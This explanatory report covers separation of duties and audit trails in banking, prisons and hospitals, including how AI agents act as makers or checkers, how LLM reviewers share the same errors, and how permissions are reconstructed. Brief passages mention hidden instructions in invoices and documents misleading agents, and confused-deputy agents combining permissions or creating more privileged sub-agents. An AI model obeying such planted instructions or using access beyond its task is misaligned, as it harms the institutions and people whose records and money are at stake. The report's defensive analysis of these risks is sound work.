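The smallest change is to make an agent the maker. The agent reads the supplier's invoice and drafts the payment, and a supervisor approves it. The agent's account needs permission to enter payments but not to approve them, add suppliers or change account numbers. The supervisor should also see the original invoice. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, the supervisor has to rely on it, as staff relied on Kerviel's explanations.

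An agent can also be the checker. It can compare every field of every payment with the contract, even the thousandth payment of the day, which a tired supervisor might approve without checking. But a human checker protects the bank partly out of self-interest. A clerk who wants to steal has to find a supervisor willing to risk prison, and the supervisor may report the clerk instead. An agent risks nothing by approving a fraudulent payment, and a dishonest employee who learns what wording gets past it can use the same wording every time.

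*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft's guidance mentions financial services in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The paper warns that if agents can approve one another's requests, the separation becomes self-approval. The bank can prevent this by fixing in software which account may approve which payments, so that the agent preparing a payment cannot choose its own checker. Even then, the bank needs to know how often both agents would miss the same error.

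### When both reviewers miss the same error

Suppose a payment is wrong and each of two reviewers has a probability *p* of missing the error. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². If the misses have a correlation *r*, the probability is

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The correlation is 0 if one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance that the other misses, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The added term is the covariance of the two misses. If each reviewer misses 5% of wrong payments (*p* = 5%), both miss 25 out of 10,000 (0.25%) at *r* = 0 and 310 (3.1%) at *r* = 0.6.

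Several teams have measured how strongly language models' errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. By a standard formula, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

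*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average, 0.21, among ten open models that judged which of two answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, found 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The table applies these figures to two payment reviewers who each miss 5% of errors.

| Correlation | Source of the figure | Both miss | Second misses if the first did |
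|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent reviewers | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.21 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, average | 1.2% | 25% |
| 0.34 | *SynthAVE*, different families | 1.9% | 37% |
| 0.39 | Kohli, average | 2.1% | 42% |
| 0.53 | *SynthAVE*, same family | 2.8% | 55% |
| 0.60 | Kohli, most similar pair | 3.1% | 62% |

These are illustrations, because none of the tests involved payments. Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the questions, many of which people also disagree about. The correlation could be higher or lower for rare errors in invoices. A bank could measure the correlation by planting known errors in test payments and counting how many both reviewers miss. That would also show whether 5% is a realistic miss rate.

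Better models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The 60% figure is not the *r* in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when different companies had built them.

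A more accurate model can still be worth having. If it halved the miss rate to 2.5% but raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.60, both reviewers would miss 1.5% of errors, down from 2.1%. That reduction is much smaller than the fourfold one the bank would get if the reviewers' misses were independent.

### What a different model adds

Another company's model can be useful as the checker because it was trained differently and so may notice different things. The figures from *SynthAVE* support this. At a 5% miss rate, using a checker from a different model family instead of the same one would cut joint misses from 2.8% to 1.9%.

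*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested whether adding a different model as a reviewer catches more errors, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original model. The experiment was small, and some records of the original model's reviews were incomplete.

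Other results are less encouraging. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted when the researchers changed the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that using different families lowered the correlation but did not remove the models' shared blind spot. It also gives limits that hold whatever the correlation: two reviewers cannot both miss more errors than the better one misses alone, and they can do better than independent reviewers only if they tend to miss different errors.

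Having several models vote is not a reliable remedy either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A maker-checker rule makes better use of what individual models know, because one objection is enough to stop a payment. It also produces more false alarms, since any of the 15 could object to a good payment, and someone would have to review each objection.

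Giving the checker different evidence may help more than giving it a different model. Two different models that read the same forged invoice may both accept it, and a hidden instruction in the file could mislead both. If the checker compares the account number with the contract on file, or with a number the supplier confirmed by telephone, the forger would have to alter that evidence too. The checker should form its view before it sees the maker's reasoning. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, reviewers who could read earlier conclusions agreed with them. For a payment large enough to harm the bank, one of the checkers should be a person with access to such outside evidence.

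### One agent with several people's rights

An agent can also defeat the separation without making any error of judgment. Suppose Ana, a clerk, and Ben, a supervisor, have each delegated rights to the same office agent. Ana asks it to enter an invoice for payment, and Ben has told it to approve routine payments. The agent enters the payment with Ana's rights and approves it with Ben's. Neither person holds both permissions, and the log shows a clerk entering the payment and a supervisor approving it, but a single program completed both steps.

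The formal rule detects this problem if the bank counts the agent as a user. The agent's permissions then include everything it can do on anyone's behalf, in this case both "enter" and "approve". The office therefore fails the test for *k* = 2, though it would pass if the bank counted only Ana and Ben. An employee who administers the agent also counts as having both permissions if that employee can direct it to use both.

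Dynamic separation can also help. The payment system would record both the person and the agent behind each step, and refuse an approval if either had helped enter the payment. Ben could still use an agent to gather documents, then approve the payment himself on a device the agent cannot operate. A bank might instead keep permissions separate by running different agents for clerks and supervisors, with no shared credentials or memory. If both agents used the same model, though, they would still tend to miss the same errors.

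Separate agents can also combine their permissions when one asks another to do something it is not permitted to do itself, which is known as the confused deputy problem. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the second agent accepts the request as legitimate partly because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. Some agents can also create and direct new agents that have permissions their creators lack. For separation of duty, the bank should count an agent and every agent it can direct as one user.

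If Bob's agent is processing an order when he moves to the payments team, it may still hold his old right to order while his new role lets it pay. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends interrupting agents mid-task when permissions change, because a check at the start of the task would miss the change. The bank would also have to keep the order's history, so that neither Bob nor his agent could authorize the payment later.

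## How prisons and jails check who changed a custody record or a release date

A clerk enters a prisoner's sentence when the prisoner arrives, and the release date may then stay in a database for ten years while other employees add credits, penalties and new court orders. A mistake made in the first week may have no effect until the prison lets the person out too early or holds them too long. At a bank, by contrast, a second employee can still stop a payment when it is about to be released.

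### The data behind a release date

Prisons keep this information in offender-management databases, which may also hold housing assignments, visits and the money in prisoners' accounts. Washington State's database is called OMNI. The Washington Governor's Office's *Investigative Report* (2016), by two former federal prosecutors, explains how the state works out a release date:

1. The court sets a base sentence. It may add an enhancement, which is extra time for using a firearm, for example.
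2. The corrections department subtracts the days the prisoner has already spent in a county jail and any credit for good behaviour there.
3. The prisoner can earn more credit in prison through good behaviour, work or school. For most crimes, total credit cannot exceed one-third of the base sentence.
4. The prisoner serves the enhancement in full, because no credit applies to it.

An employee can therefore move a release date without editing it. Changing the number of days in jail is enough, since the software recalculates the date. An auditor needs a record of changes to every figure in the calculation, as in this invented example:

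| What the auditor needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Field | Days served in county jail |
| Old value | 138 |
| New value | 168 |
| Author and time | A records clerk's own login, March 9, 14:12 |
| Legal basis | Corrected certificate from the jail, with its document number |
| Effect | Release date moves 20 days earlier |

The date moves by 20 days instead of 30 because the prisoner can no longer earn one-third credit in prison on those 30 days.

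A custody log needs to record the old value whenever someone changes a field. Without it, an auditor would know that a clerk had edited a release date but not whether the edit moved it by a day or a year, and staff could not easily restore the right date. A hospital's log of chart views doesn't need old values, since reading a chart leaves it unchanged. The legal basis for an edit matters just as much as the old value, because it explains why the clerk made the change, as an appointment explains why a doctor opened a chart.

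Staff can misuse criminal-history files and recorded phone calls without changing them, as they can hospital records. Police, courts and jails share criminal-history files, and an officer with a valid login can look up a former partner as easily as a suspect. Many prisons record prisoners' phone calls, and an employee who replays them may learn where a witness lives. Auditors of these systems therefore need a log of searches and playbacks as well as changes.

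### What the FBI requires

US agencies that use the FBI's shared files must follow its *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024). The policy applies to everyone with access, including contractors, and covers the data from creation to destruction. Its audit controls cover which events agencies log, what each record contains, how long agencies keep the records and who reviews them. Other controls require agencies to separate duties, log the use of privileged functions, and let only some privileged users manage the logs.

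The CJIS policy follows NIST's catalogue, according to *CJIS Policy & Documents*, a page from the Texas Department of Public Safety. An older FBI list of log fields, which the security company Blumira reproduces, includes the type of event, the user's identity and the outcome, much like NIST's list. An entry with these fields could record that a named clerk successfully updated a prisoner's record at 14:12. Neither list requires the old release date or the court order, so a prison that wants to audit release dates has to add them.

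Knox Systems, which sells compliance services, says in *The Complete CJIS Compliance Checklist for Agencies and Vendors* that agencies must review their logs every week. The hospital rule sets no review interval. Prisons have a reason to keep records of changes for as long as a prisoner's sentence lasts. If a clerk enters the wrong number of jail days in the first year of a 12-year sentence, it might be the last year before anyone looks for the entry.

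The current version of the policy is 6.1, from June 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026) lists its changes, none of which alters the controls on event logging, record content or retention. Texas DPS says auditors will use an older version, 5.9.5, until March 31, 2027. This has a limited effect on logging, because 5.9.5 includes the modernized audit section that the FBI's *CJIS Security Policy* (2023) introduced in version 5.9.4.

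All these controls protect information from people who might misuse it, so an agency could comply with every one and still calculate release dates with the wrong formula.

### Thirteen years of authorized mistakes

Washington did this from 2002 to 2015. In July 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the corrections department had wrongly denied some prisoners credit they had earned in jail. The ruling affected prisoners with enhancements. The department reprogrammed its software to comply, but it got the formula wrong. The Washington Governor's Office report illustrates the mistake with a prisoner who had a base sentence of 1,490 days:

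| Calculation, in days | Correct | As programmed |
|---|---|---|
| Base sentence | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| Minus days spent in jail | 138 | Not subtracted |
| Minus credit earned in jail | 69 | 69 |
| Remainder | 1,283 | 1,421 |
| One-third of the remainder, available as credit in prison | 427.7 | 473.7 |
| Total credit, including jail | 496.7 | 542.7 |
| Total credit as a share of the base sentence | 33.3% | 36.4% |

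The prisoner would get out 46 days early because the software gave credit again for the 138 days in jail, which had already earned 69 days of credit. If *B* is the base sentence, *J* the days in jail and *G* the credit earned there, the credit available in prison should have been (*B* − *J* − *G*)/3, but the software used (*B* − *G*)/3. The difference is *J*/3, so the longer someone had waited in jail, the more days early they got out. Northwest News Network reported that the median prisoner left 49 days early, which corresponds to about five months in jail for someone with the usual one-third limit.

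Access logs could not have revealed this error, because authorized employees were using approved software that worked as programmed. The investigators point out that calculating the dates by hand would not have helped either, because staff would have used the same wrong formula. That check would have relied on the formula it was supposed to test, just as employees checked Kerviel's trades against his own explanations.

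The software could have caught the error by comparing each prisoner's total credit with the legal maximum and flagging anyone above it. In the example, the total credit is 36.4%, which is more than the maximum of one-third. This check needs only the base sentence and the total credit, so it works even if nobody suspects the formula.

The state also kept poor records of the change to the formula, which affected thousands of prisoners, far more than a clerk's edit to a single file would. The records manager requested the change on July 25, 2002. The investigators could not establish exactly when programmers made it, but thought the programmers had probably finished by March 2003. The Washington Department of Corrections' *"Good Time" Compliance Timeline* puts the change in early July 2002, before the request.

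### Found by a victim's father

The department learned of the error in December 2012, when the father of a stabbing victim told it that his child's attacker, Curtis Robinson, seemed to be getting out too soon. A manager did his own calculation and agreed. The department delayed Robinson's release by 45 days, from February 5 to March 22, 2013.

The department did not recalculate anyone else's sentence by hand. A state lawyer advised that doing so for hundreds of other people was unnecessary, since the department had been releasing people early for a decade and "a few more months" would make little difference. Programmers and testers estimated that a permanent correction would take about 36 hours of work. The department approved the work in April 2013, postponed it 16 times and finished it on January 12, 2016.

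The investigators had trouble finding out why the delays happened. The manager mainly responsible could not explain them, partly because he had not recorded his reasons. The team that set the schedule met twice a week without keeping minutes, and employees outside the computing group could not see its tracking system. Staff also had to label each request in that system as a "defect" if the software did not work as specified, or an "enhancement" if the specification itself was wrong. An error that was letting people out of prison illegally would therefore count as an enhancement.

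As many as 2,176 people left prison early between July 2002 and December 2011, though the department thought up to a quarter of them might not have left early, for example because they had misbehaved and lost credit. Another 1,137 left early in the next four years, and some employees knew about the error for three of those years. Early releases made up about 3% of all releases, Northwest News Network reported. The Associated Press reported that at least two deaths had been tied to the early releases.

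The investigators recommended that the department calculate dates by hand whenever someone finds this kind of error, and that supervisors approve any further delay once a correction is overdue. They also wanted prison managers, not the computing staff, to decide which corrections come first.

### Changes under somebody else's name

In early 2017 Konrads Voits, a Michigan man, tried to get a friend out of Washtenaw County's jail by editing the jail's records. He sent employees to a copy of the county's website that captured their login details, according to SiliconANGLE's *Michigan man gets lengthy sentence for hacking prison computer system* (2018). The copy's address was "ewashtenavv.org", with two *v*'s in place of the final *w*. He also telephoned employees. He then altered the electronic records of at least one prisoner, according to *Ypsilanti Man Sentenced in Computer Intrusion Case*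 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan).

Jail employees caught the change when they reviewed the records. SiliconANGLE reports that they compared the release date with paper records. Voits could not edit the paper records over the network, so the comparison worked whichever login he had used. Nobody was released early, and Voits received an 87-month prison sentence.

Besides correcting one record, the county had to verify the electronic records of nearly every prisoner in the jail, according to the plea agreement, as quoted by the security company LIFARS (2018). Voits had taken the passwords of many current and former employees, which would have made it hard to trust an edit in the log just because it carried an employee's name. The intrusion cost the county at least $235,488.

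An attacker today would need less skill to imitate a colleague on the phone. Texas DPS warns police and jails that criminals use AI to fake the voices and faces of chiefs, sheriffs and computer administrators. It advises staff to confirm unusual requests through another trusted channel, the same kind of check as the phone call that exposed Kerviel.

Prisoners have also got into these systems from inside. At the Marion Correctional Institution in Ohio, they obtained computers meant to be taken apart in a recycling program (Ohio Inspector General, 2018, citing an April 2017 report). They hid the computers and used them with another person's credentials. Comparing logins with work schedules could reveal such use, since the login's owner may be off duty at the time.

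A more damaging breach took place in Romania in 2025. Dumitrescu's *Romanian inmate hacks into prison IT system, modifies sentences for others* summarizes the fullest chronology, which comes from a prison officers' union. A prisoner transferred to the Târgu Jiu prison in July used the credentials of an employee at a prison hospital in Dej to log in as an administrator on an information terminal meant for prisoners. At first he looked at room assignments and prisoners' movements. From August 14 he changed the balances in prisoners' accounts, and he later shortened his own sentence by entering more days than he had served. The union counted more than 300 hours of logged-in time and 15 prisoners who benefited.

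An accounting employee noticed purchases that had not reduced the balance of the intruder's account. As at Washtenaw, staff found him by comparing records that should have matched. Until he made those purchases, he had changed nothing that an accountant would reconcile. If he had altered only the days served, the accounts would have stayed in balance, and someone would have needed to compare his sentence with the court's papers to find the change.

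The prison inspectorate's findings, which Dumitrescu, in *Romanian hacker inmate reportedly helped by officer to log into prison system*, reports, divide neatly between permission and use:

| Question | Finding at Târgu Jiu |
|---|---|
| What should the account have been able to reach? | Only what the officer's duties required |
| What could it reach? | More, because the account had roles unrelated to those duties and one role had unjustified rights |
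| Who used it? | Hard to tell from the login alone, because the system allowed a shared account |

The inspectors concluded that an officer had supplied the credentials. Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, reported that the account belonged to a former director of the Dej hospital and had full administrator rights. It also mentioned a theory that a prisoner had found the credentials in access logs. Whether or not that happened here, anyone who can read a log that contains passwords can use them to impersonate the account holders.

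The prisoner had been changing records for weeks before the breach was discovered. *JustMin says security breach at Targu Jiu Penitentiary 'immediately' stopped* (Năstase, 2025) quotes Romania's justice minister as saying that the authorities had "immediately stopped" it, which can only describe what they did after the discovery. The inspectors also found that staff had reported the incident late, and the prison's director and a deputy lost their posts over it. Version 6.1 of the FBI policy now addresses this kind of delay by directing agencies to notify the responsible staff immediately, without waiting to confirm an incident.

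### Entries with no matching event

Software can also fail to save a change. At Metro Corrections, an American jail system, new entries in prisoners' files sometimes did not save, and a records manager emailed employees asking them to double-check their work before logging off. When a prisoner named Reyes pleaded guilty to lesser charges and received a shorter sentence, an employee entered it, but the software did not save it. The Daily Beast, citing an internal audit, reports that he stayed in jail for five months after his scheduled release in September 2016, until he and his lawyer noticed the error.

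In this case, an auditor would have to look up each new sentence on the court's list in the jail's system, because a list of database changes would not show the problem when nothing had been changed. Any sentence without a matching entry would need attention the same day.

A log can also contain entries for things that never happened. In August 2013 Billy Slagle, a prisoner on Ohio's death row, killed himself three days before his scheduled execution. A guard was supposed to check on prisoners every half hour. State investigators found that the guard had not made all his rounds, and that he and another guard may have altered a computerized log to make it appear that he had (Ideastream 2013).

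A hospital system automatically logs when someone opens a chart, but an officer types the entry for a cell check, so the entry doesn't prove that the check happened. Tamper-evident storage would reveal later edits, but not whether the original entry was true. An auditor can also look at when the officer made each entry. If the officer entered 12 half-hourly checks within two minutes at the end of a shift, they wrote them from memory at best.

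Better evidence has to come from a source the officer doesn't control, such as video of the corridor or an electronic tag beside each cell door that the officer must touch with a reader. The tag proves that someone brought the reader to the door, but not that they looked inside.

### Why prisoners can rarely contest a record

Hospitals get some help from patients, who may recognize a name in the access log, but prisons get less help of this kind from prisoners. A prisoner whose release date is too early has a good reason to keep quiet, so complaints mainly reveal errors that keep people locked up too long. The investigators in Washington found no sign of a complaint about the formula in ten years.

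Even those prisoners may not know that anything is wrong. Washington's corrections secretary told state senators that inmates could no longer track their sentences with marks on the wall, Northwest News Network (2016) reported. To challenge a date, a prisoner needs the court order, the jail's certificate, the credits and the formula. The agency that made the mistake usually holds most of these, and it also controls the prisoner's access to telephones, mail and computers. Reyes's challenge took five months even with a lawyer.

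A log of changes would help a prisoner show who changed the release date and when. Prisons have some reason to withhold the log, because it names officers and could reveal when staff check for contraband. The law often lets them do so. The US Privacy Act of 1974 gives people the right to see federal records about themselves, request corrections and see a list of certain disclosures, but it allows correctional agencies to exempt their files from all three.

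Prisons could release part of the log without these risks. For each change, a prisoner could receive the old and new values, the date, the legal document behind it, and the employee's job title instead of their name. That would be enough to find a missing court order or a wrong number of jail days.

### Agents in the records office

The first rules on AI in criminal justice deal with data disclosure. PCPA's *Standards Updates for 2026*, a set of police accreditation standards, tells agencies to prohibit AI use unless they have an application certified under the FBI policy and restricted to law enforcement. The stated reason is that an open AI service could expose criminal-history or treatment data to outsiders, and the agency could not take the data back. This concern is sensible, but it mainly covers what an AI system reads and sends. An agent that can write to a custody database could also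 free someone by mistake.

Parts of the FBI policy do not fit software agents well. The training requirements in version 6.1 define a general user as "a user, but not a process", which would exclude a software agent. An agency therefore has to use the agent's permissions to enforce the limits that officers learn in training.

Suppose a prison asks an agent to read court orders and enter the sentences. The agent reads an order that imposes two three-year terms, one after the other, and enters them as running at the same time. The release date is now three years too early, before any credits are applied. The log contains a valid login, an authorized change and a real court order as the legal basis. An auditor would find the mistake only by reading the order, so the log entry should identify the page and passage the agent relied on. An agent could repeat this mistake in every similar file overnight,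 while a clerk would probably affect a few files a day.

The prison can limit the damage by dividing the work. The agent proposes values for the fields, a clerk compares them with the order, and an ordinary program does the arithmetic using a numbered version of the formula. The agent's account has no permission to change the formula. Each entry includes the version number, so if the formula is wrong, staff can list every affected prisoner the same day. Two employees would still approve each release, as with a large payment.

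An agent may be more useful for checking existing release dates, if it starts from the court order and the statute. An agent given Washington's written formula would have confirmed the wrong date thousands of times. The agent should only flag the file, because it could introduce its own errors if it had permission to correct dates.

Auditing the monitoring of prisoners' calls requires different records. A person can replay only a few dozen calls in a day, so a list of those calls shows fairly well what that person learned. For software that transcribes every call, the list would include all of them and be almost useless. The auditor would need to know the search terms, who set them, which calls the software flagged and what staff did next. If an employee searched the transcripts for a former partner's name, the search itself would be the evidence, even if the employee never played a call.

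Agents could also produce false entries without anyone intending to deceive. A prison might have an agent draft the shift log from the duty schedule. If the schedule lists a round every half hour, the draft will probably show a check every half hour, including checks nobody made. The agent should receive only the readings from the cell-door tags and leave a gap where there is no reading.

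## Working out what an account was permitted to do at a past moment

A prison that finds a wrong release date can look up whose login changed it. It is harder to find out what else that login could have changed that day, because administrators may have altered the permission settings since, and access logs rarely include those settings.

An auditor can compare an account's permissions with its accesses by treating each as a set of actions on records, such as reading chart 7. For one account at time *t*, *I* is its intended permission (what it should be able to do), *E* is its effective permission (what the systems would let it do) and *X* is its exercised access (what it did). *X* builds up over time, so the auditor has to compare each access with *I* and *E* as they stood when the access happened.

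### One agent and 40,000 charts

Suppose a hospital assigns an AI agent to draft discharge letters for 12 patients. The agent's account can open all 40,000 charts in the record system. The agent opens 15 charts, including those of all 12 patients.

| Set | Charts | Where the auditor finds the number |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | 12 | The task assignment, with its patient list |
| *E* | 40,000 | The permission settings and the list of charts, both as they stood that day |
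| *X* | 15 | The access log |

The differences between the sets have separate meanings:

| Difference | Charts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| In *E* but not *I* | 39,988 | Excess permission |
| In *X* but not *I* | 3 | Misuse or error |
| In *E* but not *X* | 39,985 | Unused permission |

The three extra charts need an explanation. The agent may have opened the chart of another patient with the same name, or followed a hidden instruction in a document. One chart might also belong to the mother of a newborn on the list, in which case the list was probably wrong.

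Unused permission is easier to measure than excess permission, because nobody has to know what the hospital intended. But removing unused permission doesn't necessarily remove the excess. If an administrator cut the account back to the charts it had used, the account would keep access to the three it perhaps should never have opened, and it would lose access to charts it needed if the agent had not yet started on two of its patients.

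A fourth difference, the part of *I* outside *E*, is missing permission. It is zero here but would be two if the system had blocked two of the 12 charts. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) defines excess and missing permissions in much the same way. It measures excess as a share of everything granted, which for this agent is 39,988 out of 40,000, or 99.97%.

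### Why *E* is hard to compute

Few systems store *E* as a list. The agent's account might belong to a group called "discharge tools", itself part of a larger group called "clinical applications". The larger group might have a role that allows access to every chart except those of hospital employees, and somebody might have added an exception for one employee's chart. The underlying database has its own permissions, which could let the account read the same data another way.

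Kern (2026) describes a pharmaceutical technology company with 35,559 digital identities in a doctoral dissertation on the quality of permission data. Those identities had 253,253 user accounts, and the company managed 420,387 permissions through 13,801 roles. A financial company in the same dissertation had only 7,344 users, but their permissions were spread over 662 application systems.

An account may also be able to change its own permissions. The auditor then has to decide whether *E* covers only what the account could open with its existing permissions, or also what it could open after granting itself more access. Computer scientists have studied the broader version since the 1970s.

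### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a matrix with a row for each subject, such as an account or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects count as objects too, so one account can have rights over another.

The hospital billing account that could edit the ward nurses' group would look like this:

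| | Nurses' group | Chart 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Billing account | edit | |
| Nurses' group | | read |

The matrix changes only through commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. This one lets an account join a group and gain the group's access to a chart:

```
command JOIN(account, group, chart)
  if edit in (account, group) and read in (group, chart)
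  then enter read into (account, chart)
end
```

If the billing account runs the command, "read" appears in its empty cell for chart 7. Harrison and colleagues call it a leak when a command adds a right to a cell that did not contain it. The starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands, however long, can leak that right. Before testing for safety, the auditor should remove the subjects the hospital trusts, such as its administrators, because they can always grant access and would make almost any system count as unsafe.

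Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof uses Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. It was already known that no algorithm can always determine whether such a machine will reach its final state. The proof builds a permission system that imitates any given machine:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
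2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the subject where the machine is reading.
4. Each step of the machine becomes a command that moves these rights around.

The right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the Turing machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always detect leaks could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

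In some restricted cases, an algorithm can always decide whether a right will leak. One is when no command can create subjects or objects, but the algorithm then probably needs exponential time in the worst case. Another is when every command performs only one operation, though Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the 1976 proof of how hard this second case is. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in 1976 in which the time needed to decide grows only in proportion to the system's size.

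The theorem is less of an obstacle to most audits than it sounds, because it applies to questions about any possible series of permission changes. An auditor who wants to know what an account could open at 14:12 on March 9 without first changing any permissions only has to examine the access matrix for that moment. The auditor can also work out what the account could have reached within a fixed number of changes, such as three. A hospital can avoid much of the harder problem by preventing accounts that read charts from editing groups or roles.

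### Turning a policy into logic

Harrison and colleagues advised designers to look at restricted cases, and cloud computing companies have done so. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, has customers write their permissions in a language with no loops. Each policy is a list of statements that allow or deny certain requests. The system grants a request only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

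Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into logic. Their example concerns a university course folder. Under a narrow policy, students can read the exam, and teaching assistants can read the exam and the answers. Under a broad policy, anyone can read anything in the folder, except that students cannot read the answers. With *p* for the principal and *r* for the file, and leaving out the action because it is always reading, the policies become:

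- Narrow: (*p* = student ∧ *r* = exam) ∨ (*p* = assistant ∧ (*r* = exam ∨ *r* = answers))
- Broad: (*r* is in the folder) ∧ ¬(*p* = student ∧ *r* = answers)

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". An SMT solver is a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that there are none. Given the formula "Broad ∧ ¬Narrow", it finds values of *p* and *r*, if any exist, for which the broad policy allows a request and the narrow one does not. Here it could find a student reading the class roster. It could also find a stranger reading the answers, because the broad policy bars only students from reading them. If the university intended the narrow policy but the broad one is in force, these requests are the excess permission, *E* outside *I*.

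Some AWS users had tried to list every possible request instead, but there were far too many. Others searched their policies for suspicious patterns, which can miss less obvious errors. In one of Backes and colleagues' examples, a condition requires that if a message names its source, the source must be approved. A message that names no source also meets the condition, so anyone can send a message by leaving the source out.

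In theory these questions can take exponential time, but Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected ones within 160 milliseconds. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which does not mean "no access". The 2018 version reported which of two policies was more permissive, but did not yet show users an example of the extra access.

### Several policies at once

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but access often depends on several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role in one customer's account that tries to read a photo in another customer's storage. The request succeeds if the storage policy allows the first customer's account, even without mentioning the role, and the first customer has given the role permission. If either permission is missing, AWS refuses the request.

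An auditor who checked whether each policy allowed the role would get the last case wrong, because the storage policy doesn't mention the role. Barnett and colleagues' tool therefore checks the storage policy twice, once for the role and once for the account it belongs to.

They tested the tool on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and it agreed with the real AWS software every time. A program written from AWS's public documentation missed two unusual cases, and AWS has since changed the documentation. An auditor who worked out *E* from the earlier documentation could therefore have been wrong in such a case, even with a perfect copy of the policies.

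Amazon uses the tool to list every principal that its policies allow to reach sensitive customer data, including payment and health records. That is close to the list a hospital auditor wants, but it covers only permissions that AWS enforces. If a hospital's record system runs on AWS, the tool can show that the system's service account can read the database, but not which nurses or agents can open a chart through the system. Tools for other companies' clouds are also less developed. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to Microsoft's Azure.

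An account can also learn more than its direct permissions show. If a nightly program copies diagnoses into a spreadsheet, anyone who can open the spreadsheet can read the diagnoses without permission to open a chart. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) addresses this problem for the cloud policies of connected devices and reports finding no earlier research that did so.

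To find excess permission, the tools also need a precise statement of the intended access, *I*, but few organizations have one. According to *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, AWS's IAM Access Analyzer instead lists the access that exists, and customers decide which of it they intended. If a hospital keeps dated records of those decisions, a later auditor can also see what *I* was at the time.

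Newer policy languages make the analysis easier by design. *Cedar* (2024) presents an open-source language, widely used at AWS, that balances what policies can express against how well software can analyse them.

### Rebuilding last March's permissions

All these methods need the policies and memberships that were in force at the time. A hospital can keep them as dated snapshots of who had which permissions, together with a log of every change in between. Kern calls the second kind of record a transaction log. To reconstruct *E* for 14:12 on March 9, an auditor would:

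1. take the last snapshot before that moment;
2. apply every later grant, removal and other relevant change, in order, up to 14:12;
3. evaluate the result using the policies and the version of the software in use that day;
4. compare the answer with the access log.

The changes in step 2 include more than grants. In Kern's sample log, an administrator creates an identity for John Doe and a role called "Reviewer". The next day John Doe's record changes to show that he is an expert, and the day after that he receives the role. If a policy gave experts access automatically, the change to his record would have widened his permissions with no grant in the log. The sample entries don't show who made each change. An auditor would also need another record to find out what a reviewer could open.

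The comparison in step 4 can reveal errors in the reconstruction. Every successful access should fall inside *E*, and every request the system refused for lack of permission should fall outside it. If the agent opened a chart outside *E*, the permission records may be incomplete, the agent may have gotten around the access check, or it may still have been using a session that began before an administrator removed the permission.

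A nightly snapshot misses a powerful role that someone borrowed for 20 minutes in the afternoon, and a central change log misses a permission that an administrator added directly in one application. With both, an auditor can start from Monday's snapshot, apply Monday's logged changes and check whether the result matches Tuesday's snapshot. If it doesn't, somebody changed a permission without logging it. Some cloud services already keep part of this history. AWS Config, for example, rechecks a storage policy whenever it changes, and customers can look up the policy's earlier permissions.

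### Managers who approve the list

Organizations also try to reduce *E* through access recertification, in which managers periodically confirm that each person still needs each permission. New York requires financial companies to do these reviews yearly. Each review produces a dated list of permissions, which helps later auditors even if the managers barely read it.

The evidence suggests that many managers approve almost everything. Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists in Germany to estimate what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organizations was excessive, and the average answer was 22.8%. In an earlier case study of a real company, reviewers revoked only 1.2%. If both figures applied to a company with 10,000 permissions, managers would remove 120 and leave at least 2,160 excess ones. Two of the four researchers who ran the survey work for Nexis, which sells software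 for these reviews.

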